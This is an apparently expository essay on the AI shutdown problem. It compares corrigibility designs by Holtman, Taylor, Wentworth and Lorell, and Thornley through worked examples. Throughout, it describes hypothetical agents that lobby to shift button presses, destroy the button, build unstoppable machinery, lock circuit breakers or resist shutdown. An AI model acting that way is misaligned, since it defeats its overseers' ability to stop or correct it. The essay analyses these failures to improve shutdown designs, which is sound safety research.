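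The repaired agent also makes bad bets. Suppose it is certain that the overseer will press the button, and somebody offers it a deal in which it pays 1 now and receives 2 if the button stays unpressed. If U_S is indifferent to such payments, the agent values the deal at −1 + 2 = 1, because it evaluates U_N with the button forced to stay unpressed. But the overseer does press, so the agent loses 1 every time. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* similarly objects that such an agent will bet on the button being independent of the person pressing it. According to Arbital, a related rule from Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor might also misbehave, because the agent would assign very little probability to the actual world.

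In 2025, a participant in another online discussion independently arrived at a similar tweak. In their example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. If Alice presses a button, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay is adjusted for the difference in travel time from where he is when she presses it. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10. The adjustment accounts for traffic at that moment, so Bob can't profit by arranging for presses to coincide with traffic jams. But he also won't spend one extra minute on a route that passes close to both places. The tweak removes the incentive to manage the news, but it leaves the agent with no reason to prepare for a press.

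### A correction for every history

Everything so far involves a single press. A longer run needs a correction for every partial history, and the number of these grows quickly. Suppose a run has three steps, with two possible actions and an alarm that is on or off at each step. The first press can then come after any of 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 histories of actions and alarms. Designers can't write down all the corrections for a long task, but the agent can calculate the one it needs when the press comes.

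In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) built a sequential agent that does this. His example is a car factory. Each new petrol car gives a reward of 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while each electric car always gives 1. At each step, the agent can make 10 cars, or make 9 and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it doesn't lobby, they press it at the end of step 6.

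Write x for the state of the world just after the press, V_N(x) for the future reward of an agent that pursues the normal goal from there, and V_S(x) for that of an agent that pursues the shutdown goal. Holtman's correction is

f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

After the press, the agent pursues the shutdown goal and collects V_S(x). The correction brings its total to V_N(x), the value it would have collected if the press had not changed its goal. The same holds at earlier steps by backward induction, so the timing of the press doesn't affect a plan's value. In Holtman's simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbied at every positive level of lobbying power he tried. The corrected agent made petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric cars, without lobbying.

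This resembles the static intervention "never pressed", but the two differ when a press affects more than the agent's goal. The button has already been pressed in state x, so V_N(x) is the value of continuing with the normal goal in a world where people have seen the press and may react to it. The imagined intervention removes only the press's effect on the agent's goal. Holtman cautions that "the agent assumes nobody will ever press" is only roughly right.

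Holtman also tried a sequential version of the 2015 correction, which goes back one step and conditions on the button being pressed or unpressed. In the factory, the agent can often predict a press with certainty. The expectation given no press is then undefined, because it involves dividing by a probability of zero. Holtman's simulator used 0 in place of the undefined value, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. He argues that no other constant would have worked either.

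Dropping the conditions made the correction well defined but caused a different problem. The correction still went back one step, so it counted the last action before the press a second time. If that action was lobbying, the 9 petrol cars made in the same step were worth 18 under the normal reward and −18 under the shutdown reward, and subtracting the second from the first gave a bonus of 36. The model discounts future rewards, so an agent with enough lobbying power pushed for an earlier press to collect the bonus sooner. Holtman's f_c avoids both problems by starting from x.

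It also passes most of the coin-and-arm test. Holtman let the agent gamble one step's output on making either 20 cars or none, with an arm that pressed the button after a loss. The agent with the 2015 correction gambled at every winning probability he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent with f_c refused at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at 0.5 and accepted at 0.6 and 0.7, as an agent weighing only the odds would. However, when it accepted, it also built the arm, because the gamble was not offered without it. Holtman suggests making such arms expensive and relies on the agent finding the same gamble without one.

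The corrected agent is wasteful in other ways. In one simulation it stopped production in step 6 to install equipment that would double its output of petrol cars, even though it knew the button would be pressed at the end of that step and that it would never use the equipment. In another, it wouldn't give up one car to prevent a fault that would later stop it making electric cars.

The minus sign causes trouble here as well. To complete a proof, Holtman needed to assume that the world reacts in the same way to the agent whichever reward function is in its memory. He then found that an agent could exploit a world where this was false by building a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects an agent with the pure shutdown function. The real agent carries the combined function, so the device never goes off in the real run. It does go off in the imagined run used to compute V_S(x),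 which lowers the amount subtracted and raises the compensation. This resembles a failure of consistency, because the real and imagined runs should have the same value after a press and the device makes them differ. Holtman's improved correction keeps the combined function in memory during the imagined run, so the device doesn't go off there either.

### Does Holtman's agent build unstoppable successors?

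Holtman claims that his agent meets all five of the 2015 desiderata, including the one about successors. He attributes part of the earlier failure to a model in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function, so the agent never has to protect it. A critic in the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* rejected the claim after about an hour with the paper. The critic argued that before the button is pressed, the agent acts as though it will pursue its normal goal forever, so it has no reason to make its successors stoppable. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulations, in which the agent with the full design builds a stoppable successor.

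Holtman is right about changes to the agent's own reward function. Suppose the agent could damage its shutdown goal, so that its behaviour after a press would be worth −1,000 by the original standard instead of 0. The benchmark V_S(x) assumes an agent with the original shutdown goal, so it stays at 0 and the agent expects to lose 1,000. Holtman proves that this gives the agent a reason to keep the shutdown goal intact if there is any chance of a press and the alternatives are otherwise equal. An unstoppable machine, however, is part of the world x, so it lowers the actual result and the benchmark by the same amount, and the two losses cancel, as in Theorem 6.

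For machines, the answer depends on what makes them stop. In Holtman's simulation, the agent can build a second petrol line that stops when the main agent sends it a signal, or one that never stops. With f_c alone, the agent is indifferent, because in the imagined continuation it keeps pursuing petrol cars and never sends the signal. The critic's test instead compares a machine that makes petrol cars forever with one that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. The button is down in state x, so the second machine switches even in the imagined continuation. It then earns 1 per step while the first earns 2, so with f_c alone the agent strictly prefers the machine that ignores the button, as the critic predicted.

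Holtman's full design adds a penalty, g_c, of 10,000 at every step where an agent pursuing the shutdown goal from then on could expect a total reward of less than 5. If the machines run indefinitely and the button will be pressed, this penalty leads the agent to avoid the machine that ignores the button, contrary to what the critic suspected. That machine would incur the penalty forever, because the shutdown reward counts each of its cars as −2, while the other machine would stop incurring it after the press.

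But a small enough unstoppable line avoids the penalty. If the factory can still make 10 electric cars per step after a press, and an unstoppable line makes 4 petrol cars, the shutdown reward is 10 − 8 = 2 per step. At Holtman's discount rate, this totals 20 for a factory that runs indefinitely, well above the threshold. Holtman himself points out that an unstoppable line making only petrol engines would never incur the penalty either, because the shutdown reward counts complete cars. To cover such cases, he relies on the agent having its own incentives to keep control of its subagents, such as being able to give them new tasks when its plans change.

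## Holding a ten-step record of presses fixed: Taylor's paperclip game

Holtman's agent waits until somebody presses the button and then collects its compensation. Another way to handle a long run is to hold every press decision fixed while the agent compares its plans. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor worked out a version of this in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), apparently the first work to intervene on a whole history of presses. Taylor credits the idea to Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, and tries it on a game in which an agent makes paperclips for up to ten steps. Holding the presses fixed is the rule suspected on Arbital of giving the actual world very little probability.

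The aim is more general than shutdown: an agent should maximise some quantity without counting any effects it has through one particular variable. For example, if an agent maximises a reward signal but ignores every effect that runs through the source code of the program computing the reward, it has no reason to rewrite that code. In the shutdown problem, the variable is the button.

### Causal indifference

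Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the single-press version of this idea causal indifference, and credit it to another of Taylor's posts from 2016. The agent scores each whole plan π as the repaired 2015 design scored a first action, and picks the plan with the highest total:

E[U_N | do(no press); π] + E[U_S | do(press); π]

Carey and Everitt describe this as asking the agent to prepare for a shutdown instruction without trying to influence whether one comes. Neither the original 2015 agent nor Bob, on his way to Tower Bridge, had any reason to prepare. Under the new score, with a U_S that rewards reaching St Paul's early, Bob takes a detour that adds one minute to his trip to the bridge and saves five on the way to the cathedral, because it is worth −1 + 5 = 4.

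Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent follows shutdown requests under certain assumptions, but they consider only one yes-or-no request. Their formula also adds up the two cases without weighting them by the probability of a press. A run with many chances to press needs a weight for every oversight history, and Taylor takes these weights from the agent's own behaviour.

### A best reply to the agent's own presses

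In the notation used so far, her objective is

v_π(π′) = Σ_b Pr(b | π) × E[U | do(B = b); π′]

If the agent followed a plan π, each oversight history b would have some probability. To score a rival plan π′, we force the presses to match each history in turn, run π′ against them, and average its utility using those probabilities. The agent may settle on π only if no rival scores higher than π itself. In game theory terms, π has to be a best reply to the presses it produces.

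A rival plan π′ gets no credit for changing the presses, because they are drawn from the distribution under π whatever π′ does. In the g-formula, a probability distribution over static interventions replaces the overseer's factor. This distribution depends on π, but once a history of presses has been drawn, nothing that happens during the imagined run can change it.

The odds could also come from a separate distribution over actions that the agent doesn't optimise, as in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), a response to Taylor and Olah. A commenter objected that such odds may have little to do with real life. If the reference plan acts at random and nobody would press the button in response, the agent is confident that nobody will ever press it, so it makes no effort to check whether somebody has. The note's formula also conditions on the presses. A comment three years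 later pointed out that this lets the agent manage the news by entering a lottery and arranging for a press if it loses. Using do(b) instead prevents this.

Sometimes no deterministic plan is a best reply to itself. One commenter on Taylor's post gave an example. An agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent scores 1 if the two numbers differ. The agent therefore always scores 0. If it settles on 0, the opponent answers 0, and with that answer held fixed, an output of 1 would have scored better. Settling on 1 fails in the same way. Only a fair coin toss is a best reply to itself, because either output then has an imagined score of ½ against an answer that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

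Once the agent can randomise, a solution always exists. Taylor proves this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash had used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. Taylor considers all probability mixtures over plans and, for each mixture, the mixtures that are best replies to it. Every mixture has at least one best reply, and blending two best replies gives another. The best replies also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of mixtures and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the mixtures. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some mixture is a best reply to itself. The theorem doesn't apply to a bare list of plans, because there is nothing in between two items on a list. Computing a solution is usually as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

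### The game with four actions

In the one-shot version of the paperclip game, the agent has four actions. Making ten paperclips causes the humans to press the button. The utility is the number of paperclips if the button stays unpressed, and otherwise a reward for shutting down.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility with no press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
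| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary utility maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. Taylor's agent can't settle on that, because with the button held unpressed it would do better to make 10 paperclips and leave the button alone. It can't settle on making 10 paperclips either, because that leads to a press, and with the press held fixed it would do better to shut down at once. But if it shuts down at once, the button isn't pressed, and making 10 paperclips is the better choice again. Nor can it settle on pressing the button itself, which scores 5 when shutting down at once would score 10.

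Let p be the probability of a press under the agent's own mixture. Shutting down at once has an imagined value of 10p, and making 10 paperclips has an imagined value of 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = ½, so the agent chooses each with probability ½. Its expected value in the imagined world is then 5, which is more than it would get from pressing the button (2.5) or destroying it (4.5).

The design thus removes both reasons to tamper with the button, but the agent's real utility is always 0. Whenever it makes paperclips, somebody presses the button and the paperclips add no utility. Whenever it shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and it has no paperclips.

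### Ten steps and a human who presses at eight

In the longer game, the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button or shut down at each of ten steps. Shutting down lasts for the rest of the game. Once 8 paperclips exist, the human presses the button, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent can see whether anyone has pressed. If nobody ever presses, the utility is the number of paperclips. If somebody does, it is the number of steps the agent spends shut down, including any before the press. Shutting down at step 1 is then worth 10, and at step 9 it is worth 2.

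Taylor goes through four obvious plans, each of which fails.

| Plan | When a press comes | Real utility | Best reply to the same presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a paperclip at every step | Step 8 | 0 | Shut down at once, 10 |
| Shut down at once | Never | 0 | Make a paperclip at every step, 10 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | Never | 9 | Make a paperclip at every step, 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Step 1 | 9 | Shut down at once, 10 |

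(The post gives the first of these best replies a value of 9, but its own rule for counting steps gives 10.) Most designers would want the agent to work until the human presses and then stop. This plan also fails, because it actually earns 2, while an agent that had shut down at the start would have earned 10 with a press at step 8 held fixed.

Taylor then proposed a mixture. Half the time, the agent makes 7 paperclips and shuts down at step 8. Otherwise it makes 8 and shuts down at step 9. The human presses in half of the runs, so with the presses held independent of the plan, the two halves of the mixture are worth

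0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 and 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

Taylor thought 5 was the best possible value when the button had a 50% chance of being pressed after step 8. A commenter agreed and argued that any mixture would work if it gave the press a 50% probability without the agent touching the button.

A reply to that comment described a better plan, in which the agent makes 8 paperclips and then looks at the button. If somebody has pressed it, the agent shuts down for the last two steps. Otherwise it makes two more paperclips. Against the same presses, this plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the original mixture isn't a best reply to itself. The calculation had left out the agent's ability to see the button. Another mixture that the post lists as optimal, 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half, has the same problem.

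The commenter then redid the analysis. Let p be the probability of a press after step 8. Pressing or destroying the button only wastes a step, and once the agent sees a press it should shut down. That leaves these plans:

- Shut down at once: 10p
- Make n paperclips, for n from 1 to 8, then shut down: 10p + (1 − 2p)n
- Make 9 paperclips, but stop on seeing a press: 9 − 7p
- Make 10 paperclips, but stop on seeing a press: 10 − 8p

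If p is at most one half, aiming for 10 paperclips is best, but an agent that always does so makes a press certain. If p is above one half, every plan that stops after 1 to 8 paperclips is worse than shutting down at once, and aiming for 9 is worth 1 − p less than aiming for 10. That leaves shutting down at once and aiming for 10, which have equal value when 10p = 10 − 8p, or p = 5/9.

The human presses exactly when the agent goes for 10 paperclips, so the agent must go for 10 with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9. Either plan has an imagined value of 50/9. The next-best plan, making one paperclip and then shutting down, is worth 49/9, and destroying the button before making 9 paperclips is worth 46/9. The solution therefore passes the test, and the agent leaves the button alone.

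The post also raises the worry that the agent might keep making paperclips after a press. Taylor had looked for a stable rule to prevent this but found none. In the corrected solution, the agent stops at step 9 because shutting down for the last two steps is worth 2 and further paperclips are worth nothing.

### Where the missing utility goes

When the agent goes for 10 paperclips, it makes 8, the human presses the button, and the agent shuts down for two steps, which is worth 2. When the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button and it has made no paperclips, which is worth 0. The solution's real expected utility is therefore 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 0 = 10/9, or about 1.1, far below 50/9.

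The imagined value is higher because it treats the plan and the press as two independent draws.

| Plan | Press after step 8 (probability 5/9) | No press (probability 4/9) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for 10 paperclips (probability 5/9) | 2 | 10 |
| Shut down at once (probability 4/9) | 10 | 0 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives

(25 × 2 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 10 + 16 × 0) / 81 = 450/81 = 50/9.

Both combinations worth 10 are impossible in the real game, because nobody presses the button of an agent that has shut down at the start or lets an agent with a working button get past 8 paperclips. Together they have a probability of 40/81 in the imagined world, just under half, and supply eight ninths of the imagined value. This partly supports Arbital's suspicion about the actual world, which would be a more serious concern in a long task where the exact timing of each press depended on what the agent had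 just done.

Real and imagined utility differ because observing a press is different from forcing one. Real utility averages E[U | b; π] over the histories, so an unpressed button is proof that the agent shut itself down. Imagined utility averages E[U | do(b); π], in which an unpressed button is no evidence about the agent. For a single fixed plan in a world without chance, only one history can occur and the two averages agree. They differ here because the agent randomises and the human's press depends on the result of the draw.

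Logs of past runs wouldn't help an agent estimate the imagined value, since the two combinations that matter most never appear in them. This is a failure of positivity, as with the alarm that always brought a press. Taylor's agent needs a causal model good enough to predict the value of ten paperclips if the human, for some unexplained reason, didn't press.

The loss comes partly from holding the presses fixed and partly from requiring the odds to match the agent's own behaviour. An agent that made 7 paperclips and stopped would really earn 7 without touching the button, but it would be stopping short to avoid a press, which the design is partly meant to prevent. If the odds of a press after step 8 were instead fixed at one half, as in an equally weighted version of causal indifference, working until the press would be worth 6 and shutting down at once would be worth 5. The agent would work,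 stop when the human pressed, and really earn 2. Its odds would be wrong, since its behaviour makes the press certain, but it would still earn more than the agent with accurate odds. If the fixed odds were above 5/9, though, it would shut down at the start of every run.

The solution also depends on which steps the shutdown reward counts. In this game, a press rewards the agent for every step it has spent shut down, including steps before the press. If the reward counted only the steps after the press, working until the human presses would be a best reply to itself, with a real and imagined value of 2, and the agent would have no need to randomise. However, pressing the button at step 1 and then shutting down would also be a best reply to itself. With a press at step 1 held fixed, nothing the agent does in that step affects its utility, so it loses nothing by pressing the button itself. Kakutani's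 theorem guarantees that a solution exists but not that it is unique, so the agent may press the button even though it gains nothing by doing so. A small penalty for the agent pressing the button would rule this out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, avoid the search for a self-consistent plan by using events that the agent can't influence. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If it adds up its rewards for the two jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. One remedy is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then serves only people it believes to be adults. But the actual wristband no longer has any effect, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that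 this remedy fails when humans need the actual event to give them control, as with a shutdown button. For that case they propose stand-in events that the agent can't influence, such as a random ID check by a human, chosen so that the agent pursues the right reward once the real event is certain.

### A coin that announces the press

Another objection, from the comments on Taylor's post, applies even if the agent has no influence over the button. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it isn't, and every other outcome is worth 0.

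The sensible plan is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. With α = 6 and β = 4, its actual expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. But do(b) cuts the link between the coin and the button, so in the imagined world the coin gives no information about whether the button is pressed. The agent therefore gives the press a probability of one half whatever the coin shows, and prefers a paperclip, with an expected value of 0.5 × 6 = 3, to a staple, with an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

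| Plan | Imagined value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 3 | 3 |
| Always make a staple | 2 | 2 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 2.5 | 5 |

The agent always makes paperclips and gives up 2 of the 5 it could have had. It would be willing to follow the coin only if α and β happened to be equal, and even then it would have no positive reason to.

Another commenter saw nothing wrong with this. The coin matters only because it affects the button, and the designers asked the agent to ignore effects through the button, so the agent ignores the coin. The commenter who had raised the example answered that this violates a further requirement, that a good agent should respond to events that tend to accompany a press without trying to influence the press. People can see a hand reaching for the button several steps before it gets there, and humans may decide to press because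 lightning has struck the agent or because it has started making too many paperclips. An agent that noticed such signs could conclude that its goal was probably wrong and begin to shut down safely before it did more damage. None of the formal designs known to the commenter did this.

The objection seems right about the coin. Taylor's stated aim was for the agent to ignore the effects its own action has through the button. The agent's choice of paperclip or staple can't change how the coin lands, so ignoring the coin's effect on the button protects nobody. Under the dynamic regime "press if and only if the coin landed heads", the sensible plan would be worth 5 and the agent would have no opening for manipulation. The defence is stronger for signs that the agent can influence. If a growing pile of paperclips counted as evidence of a coming press, the agent could make the press more or less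 likely by managing the pile, which would restore its incentive to manipulate the button.

One could try to get both benefits by updating the odds during the run. A proposal in the discussion of *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* has the agent recalculate the probability of a press at each step, using everything it has done and seen so far but not the action it is now considering. After seeing heads, the agent would be certain of a press and make a paperclip, and after tails it would make a staple. It would also start watching the button as soon as it had done something that might provoke a press.

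A reply in the same discussion objected that this agent isn't reflectively stable, meaning that it would want to change its own decision rule. At an early step it treats the press as an independent draw from its current odds, so it sees no point in letting its later self revise those odds. In the coin game, before the toss, it values a later self that follows the coin at 2.5 and one that always makes paperclips at 3. So it would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid ever looking at the coin, although not looking would reduce its real expected utility from 5 to 3, before subtracting what it gave up.

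## One evaluation for each time of first press

Taylor's agent averages over all the oversight histories, so it needs a probability for each one. In the paperclip game, those probabilities led it to shut down immediately in four runs out of nine. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* instead gives each history of presses its own evaluator, and the evaluators bargain over what the agent does. This requires no probabilities for the histories.

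### Two subagents with vetoes

The simplest version uses the 2015 model, with one chance to press between the agent's two actions. The agent contains two subagents, each maximising expected utility under its own counterfactual:

- The working subagent maximises E[U_N | do(no press), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[U_S | do(press), observations].

The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. If either vetoes it, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents reason well and can sign binding contracts, and that the default is not the best possible outcome for either of them.

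The subagents would first agree to a bet on whether the button will be pressed. The working subagent acts as though nobody will press it, so it gives up nothing by promising the shutdown subagent full control after a press. The shutdown subagent likewise gives up nothing by promising the working subagent control if the button stays unpressed. The winner of the bet chooses the second action, so the agent pursues U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. Either subagent can veto the first action, so that action must do at least as well as the default under U_N in a world without a press, and under U_S in a world with one.

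The vetoes handle unstoppable machinery better than causal indifference did. Suppose the default is to build nothing, which is worth 0 under both utility functions. Unstoppable machinery is worth −1,000 to the shutdown subagent, so that subagent vetoes the project. Raising the machinery's value under U_N by 2,000 doesn't remove the veto, though it would have been enough to favor building if the two scores were summed. The working subagent can't offer anything in exchange for dropping the veto either, because it has already given up its influence in the only world that matters to the shutdown subagent.

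But the shutdown subagent can also veto all work, and has no reason to agree to any if doing nothing is the best outcome U_S allows. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the design's open problems. One commenter suggested adding an action that does nothing except give the shutdown subagent a small reward, so that the default is no longer its best option.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the agent won't manipulate the button. Neither subagent thinks anything can affect the button, so neither has a reason to try, but Wentworth and Lorell worry that bets with outsiders might give the subagents a reason.

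### A prize and a losing bet

One commenter described a case in which both subagents seemed to favour a plan to manipulate the button. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. Somebody presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both scenarios are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the agent wins a prize that includes control of the button, which is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The agent has to decide in advance what it would do with the button after winning.

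| After winning | Working subagent, given no press | Shutdown subagent, given a press | Working subagent, do(no press) | Shutdown subagent, do(press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition on the button, both gain from a promise not to press, because the working subagent can count the prize and the shutdown subagent can leave it out. The reply was that the design uses do(), which keeps the probability of the prize at one third in both imagined worlds, so the promise gains them nothing. The commenter accepted this and moved on to other objections. This is the same problem as with the coin and the arm, and the intervention deals with it in the same way.

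Like the repaired 2015 agent, though, this one loses bets to anyone who knows that presses follow human decisions. Suppose the overseer will decide to press with probability 0.3. An outsider offers a deal that applies only if the button stays unpressed: the agent pays 2, and gets 10 if the overseer had decided to press. With the button forced to stay unpressed, the working subagent still assigns probability 0.3 to the overseer having decided to press, so it values the deal at −2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1. The shutdown subagent doesn't object, because it expects a press, which would void the deal. In reality, an unpressed button means that the overseer decided not to press, so the agent loses 2 whenever the deal applies.

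A reply to this objection said that some inefficiency of this kind might be acceptable in a corrigible agent. It also suggested adding a third subagent that doesn't care what the agent does and only tries to profit from the internal betting, using the original world model without any intervention. That would correct the odds, but the reply left open whether it would bring back the motive to influence the button. It probably would if the third subagent had any say over actions, because a trader holding a claim that pays out on a press can profit by causing one.

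### Adding a subagent for each step

With only two subagents, the button is safe for one step. If nobody presses it at the first opportunity, the working subagent wins the bet and controls the agent from then on. Its counterfactual covered only that first opportunity, so it now expects that somebody may press the button later. One commenter pointed out that this subagent will eventually destroy the button.

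Wentworth and Lorell's version for longer runs has one subagent for each time T at which the first press could come, and one for the case where it never comes:

- Subagent T maximises E[U_S | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations].
- The never-pressed subagent maximises E[U_N | do(unpressed at every step), observations].

Each subagent agrees in advance to hand its influence to the one that corresponds to the actual time of first press. If step 1 passes without a press, subagent 1 drops out. If the first press comes at step 7, subagent 7 takes over. Until the first press, every remaining subagent has a veto, so the agent can't build machinery that would make a later shutdown go badly.

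The bargain brings back something like Taylor's odds. When expected-utility maximisers reach an efficient bargain, they in effect maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, at least if they can randomise between plans. The agent then ranks plans by

score(π) = Σ_T w_T × E[U_T | do(first press at T); π]

where U_T is the utility function of subagent T, and the sum includes "never". In the discussion, one of the replies said that the combined agent's probabilities for the button would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power. The weights therefore don't have to match how the overseer behaves, and someone has to choose them.

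A commenter objected that a design with exponentially many vetoes would never do anything, because even if each subagent rarely used its veto, one almost always would. If each subagent independently vetoed a given action with probability 0.01, the 51 subagents for a 50-step run would block it 40% of the time. A pause button needs one subagent for each full history of presses, so a ten-step run needs 1,024 subagents, which would block almost every action. Another commenter replied that subagents for neighbouring times become more alike as they become more numerous. This reply works well for the first press, because the subagents for steps 30 and 31 prefer nearly the same preparations. It is weaker for a pause button or a richer set of instructions, where two histories can require quite different behaviour.

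Thornley raised a different problem with the vetoes. Suppose the default yields 0 at every step, while an investment loses 1 at the first step and yields 10 at each later step. The subagent that expects a press at step 2 counts only the loss, so it vetoes the investment. The reply was that this subagent has a different utility function, U_S, which need not count the lost unit.

That saves the investment, but it leaves the never-pressed subagent as the only one with an interest in the agent's ordinary work, and that subagent always plans for a full run. Suppose a project yields −1 at each of the first 49 steps and 100 at step 50. The project is worth 51 to the never-pressed subagent. But if the overseer presses with probability 0.1 at each step, the agent takes the loss for about ten steps on average and reaches step 50 in fewer than 1% of runs, so the project's expected value is about −9.4.

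### A button that works and a button that people can reach

None of the subagents would veto a plan to remove the button, because subagent T expects a press at time T whatever has happened to the button by then, and the never-pressed subagent expects no press at all. The design relies instead on no subagent having a reason to remove it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the design doesn't try to make the agent maintain the button or look after its operators, and that if an action killed the operators as a side effect, the agent wouldn't particularly care.

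The bet also gives the subagents an interest in reading the button accurately. Each expects the reading to go its way, so each expects that an error could only hurt it. One reply presented this as a strength, because the agent would tamper with the signal only to make it more reliable. The commenter with the prize example worried that, because people might cut a wire or stand in front of the camera, both subagents would be happy to see the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans nearby. The agent would then have excellent information about the button, but nobody could press it.

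### Fifty steps without a press

As runs get longer, the counterfactuals describe histories that occur less often. If the overseer presses with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance that a 50-step run has no press is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. In 10,000 logged runs, the first presses would be distributed roughly as follows.

| First press | Expected number of runs |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1,000 |
| Step 10 | 387 |
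| Step 25 | 80 |
| Step 50 | 6 |
| Never | 52 |

Positivity holds because every history has some chance of occurring, but subagent 50 has about six relevant runs to learn from, spread over all the plans the agent has tried.

The shortage is worse for dangerous plans. Suppose the overseer presses with probability 0.5 after an alarm and 0.02 otherwise. A careful plan that sets off an alarm with probability 0.05 at each step gets through 50 steps without a press in about one run in ten. A reckless plan that sets one off with probability 0.5 does so in about one run in 3.5 million. The agent therefore has the least evidence about the plans whose value a never-pressed counterfactual is most likely to overestimate.

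An agent can partly make up for this by learning how the world changes from step to step. If step 40 works the same way as step 4, the many short runs provide evidence about both. That assumption is reasonable for a robot moving boxes, but much less so for the overseer, whose reactions depend on what has happened so far.

The overseer's reactions matter because Wentworth and Lorell's intervention keeps the button unpressed without changing her wish to press it. If she still tries with probability 0.1 at each step, she makes five attempts on average in a 50-step run, and at least one in 99.5% of runs. The never-pressed subagent is therefore almost always planning for a world in which she has tried to press the button and found that it doesn't work.

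She might then call an engineer or walk over to the circuit breaker. Suppose that U_N assigns 50 to a full run and 10 to a run that ends at the breaker, and that she goes to the breaker with probability 0.8. The never-pressed subagent then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. If the agent can lock the breaker by giving up 2 units of utility, that subagent expects 48. The shutdown subagents have no reason to object unless U_S happens to favor keeping the breaker usable, since each expects the button to work at its assigned press time. The agent therefore has a strong reason to disable every other means of stopping it, even though it no longer has a reason to tamper with the button.

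The late subagents plan for an even stranger overseer. In a real run with a first press at step 50, she was probably content until then. In the world subagent 50 imagines, she may have spent 49 steps pressing a button that did nothing until step 50, so even the six real runs would be a poor guide to her state of mind there.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Wentworth and Lorell's proposal grew partly out of discussions with Thornley, who also has the agent evaluate its options separately for each time of shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible run, and its length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down for any reason. The agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference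 if it would choose between them at random.

An agent of this kind that likes paperclips always picks a ten-step run with 8 paperclips over a ten-step run with 7. It chooses at random between either of these and a three-step run with 2 paperclips, and it would still do so if the short run had 3 paperclips or 3,000. Its preferences are incomplete, because no single scale can rank all its options. The theorems that make the shutdown problem look so hard assume complete preferences, under which any improvement to one of two equally good options breaks the tie.

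Thornley argues that this does not imply that the agent would also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because an agent out in the world always chooses between gambles, in which the length of the run is uncertain. A competent agent gives every length some probability whichever option it takes. If it gave a length no probability, no later evidence could persuade it that the length was possible. The implications of POST for gambles depend on a few further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet.

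The most important of these is that the agent won't pay to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley's illustration is an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your free flavour and the seller offers to bias it for a dollar. If you have no preference between the flavours, you keep your dollar. Applied to the length of a run, this gives a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality, and that resembles one from earlier work called Timestep Dominance:

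**Neutrality.** Suppose X and Y give positive probability to the same lengths. If the agent prefers X to Y given at least one of these lengths, and likes X at least as much as Y given each of the others, it always chooses X over Y.

In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can use the first step either to make one and allow shutdown, or to resist shutdown. If it is still running at the second step, it makes two.

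| Action | Paperclips if it runs for 1 step | Paperclips if it runs for 2 steps | Chance of running for 2 steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip at either length. Thornley argues that the same holds in nearly every real case, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. One exception is an agent that blocks the button by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of it.

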